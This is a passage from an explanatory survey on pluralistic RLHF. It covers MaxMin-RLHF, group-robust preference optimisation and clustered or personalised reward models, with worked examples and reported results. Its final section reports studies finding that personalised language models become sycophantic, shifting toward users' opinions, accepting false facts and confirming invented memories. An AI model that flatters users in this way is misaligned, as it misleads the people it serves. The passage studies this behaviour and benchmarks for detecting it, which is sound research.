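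Training the language model on these scores can make the imbalance worse. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. If the original model gives A and B equally often, the optimal trained model gives A with odds of 9^(1/β) to 1. The minority then gets its preferred answer 10% of the time if β = 1, 1.2% of the time if β = 0.5, and about once in 3.5 billion attempts if β = 0.1.

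As in the running example, a larger model does not help unless it also receives some information about the group.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that one reward model cannot represent groups with different preferences. Let φ be the pooled model's parameters and φ_u those of a model for group u, which supplies a share η_u of the comparisons. Under their conditions,

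‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / (4D),

where D limits the size of the features. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 1 in the A-and-B example. The lower limit is then nine times as high for the minority as for the majority. The pooled coefficients in the running example are likewise nine times as far from θ_B as from θ_A.

Their impossibility theorem extends this to the language model. A model trained on the pooled reward must do worse for a group than that group's own best model, and the gap grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The exact rate is doubtful because the theorem's bound is proportional to ε(1 − η_u), while the outlined proof squares the distance above, which would give a weaker bound when this product is small.

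To learn the groups and their reward models together, they use expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with one reward model for each assumed group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model under which that rater's choices are most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its assigned raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the models settle.

They then train a single language model to maximise the expected reward of the least satisfied group. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

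In the A-and-B example, suppose people get a satisfaction of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. The max-min policy gives each answer half the time. The minority's satisfaction rises from about 0 to 0.5, but the majority's falls from 1 to 0.5 and the average falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If there is also an answer C that gives everyone 0.8, the max-min policy always gives C. The method therefore works best when a good compromise exists. If the system knew each user's group, separate policies could give everyone a satisfaction of 1.

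In one experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short, satisfying both groups.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played the raters. With equal groups, one reward model was 67% accurate for one group and 70% for the other. When the first group was ten times as large, these figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than guessing for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained language model's answers beat the original model's, using three pairs of groups:

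| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10:1 ratio | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Balancing the groups alone raised the minority's win rate by 7 to 8 points, and MaxMin-RLHF added another 2 to 8 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points because there were only 50 test prompts.

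### Group-robust preference optimisation

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) also keep one language model, but they add the user's group to the prompt so the model can give different groups different answers. They skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. As in Group DRO, groups with higher losses get more weight during training. Here the weights mainly determine how well the model learns each group's preferences, whereas MaxMin-RLHF is designed to find one answer that suits everyone.

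The method was tested on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). It improved loss and accuracy for the worst-off country compared with unweighted training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two weakest were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so weighting countries by the inverse of their number of examples would have helped it least.

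The method does not protect minorities within a country, because training treats each country's most popular answer as correct. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that reweighting has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

### Clustered and personalised reward models since 2025

Results with human raters have been modest. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divides 21 raters into two clusters. A single reward model for all raters picked the preferred answer 52.1% of the time, while separate models for each cluster were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so none of the models had learned much.

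Splitting seems to help mainly when people really disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses experts that depend on raters' demographics. They helped most on a safety dataset, where raters often disagreed, and did about as well as other methods on politeness and toxicity. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated control tasks. With the same total number of comparisons, a mixture of experts had a negligible advantage over a related single model with 10 annotators and a substantial one with 100.

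More accurate reward models may not lead to much better answers. *PEBS* cites a 2025 test of personalised preferences in which reward model accuracy and the accuracy of the resulting language models had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31.

### Too few comparisons

Many people provide too little data to train a reward model for each of them. PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rate answers from language models, has at most 50 judgments per person, which *Drift* (2025) considers too few to build a reliable reward model for each user. Another collection, Community Alignment, has more data for its most active raters. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses 200 of these raters, who made a median of 225 comparisons each.

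One remedy is to start from the shared model. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's data, so that it mostly learns the majority's preferences, and then fine-tunes a copy on each minority's data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new users, and tests this with 50 comparisons from each new user in a Reddit dataset.

Another remedy is to describe each person by a few numbers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a shared set of reward functions V_1 to V_K and gives rater n the reward

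r_n(x, y) = Σ_k w_nk V_k(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and the weights w_nk sum to one. With eight functions, the developer has to estimate only seven free numbers for each rater. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a similar method to learn the preferences of new users. As with shared layers, though, the weights cannot recover anything that the shared functions leave out.

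These remedies may also make clusters less necessary. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly evaluates shared or cluster models before adapting them to each user's data. A cluster model's advantage in those evaluations may disappear after adaptation.

### Unstable groups of raters

With few comparisons per rater, an algorithm can also put raters in the wrong group. Suppose the algorithm has the correct reward models for a 90% majority and a 10% minority. On questions where the groups disagree, each rater follows their own group 70% of the time. With five such questions per rater, step 2 of expectation-maximisation misplaces 16% of raters. Because the majority is larger, majority raters make up 64% of the minority's cluster. With 15 questions, they still make up 32%.

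The algorithm could require stronger evidence before placing someone in the minority cluster, such as four of the five choices. This would reduce the majority's share of that cluster from 64% to 34%, but would also put 47% of the real minority in the wrong cluster.

Simulated raters can make clustering look easier than it is. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, the algorithm placed every rater correctly after four rounds, but the two groups were equally large and had clearly different preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also uses equal groups, with 20 simulated raters each for concise, detailed and technical answers. Small groups with vaguer preferences would be a harder test.

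*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward models, without assigning raters to groups, so that the share of models scoring one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. In the A-and-B example, models with a tenth of the total weight would score B higher. The improvement levelled off at about six models. This method preserves the minority's view without identifying who holds it, but it can't determine which answer a particular user wants.

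### Telling each group what it wants to hear

A model fitted to one group's preferences may become sycophantic, meaning that it adapts its answers to please users even when those answers are wrong. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that the boundary between sycophancy and personalisation is unclear.

Evidence supports this concern even when developers only add information about the user to the prompt. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compares personalised and generic responses in debates. The personalised response was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons on average, where 50% would mean no difference. In a closer test of one model, demographic details alone substantially increased this openness, while neutral text had no significant effect.

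*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) finds that stored user profiles are associated with more agreement in several models, but not in GPT 5.1. It also points out that models can adapt to users in many ways without becoming sycophantic. For example, a model can give one person a short answer and another a detailed one without changing the facts.

Developers can therefore split only the preferences that legitimately differ. Groups may want answers with different lengths, tones or priorities, but the correct answer to a factual question is the same for everyone. Developers can therefore train and test for factual accuracy on all groups' data, using one standard. *MiCRo* (2025) lets the weights on several reward models depend on the prompt, which could allow more personalisation for a request for advice than for a question about medicine. Developers can check the result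 with *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests separately whether a personalised model accepts false facts, confirms invented memories or always takes the user's side in moral disputes.
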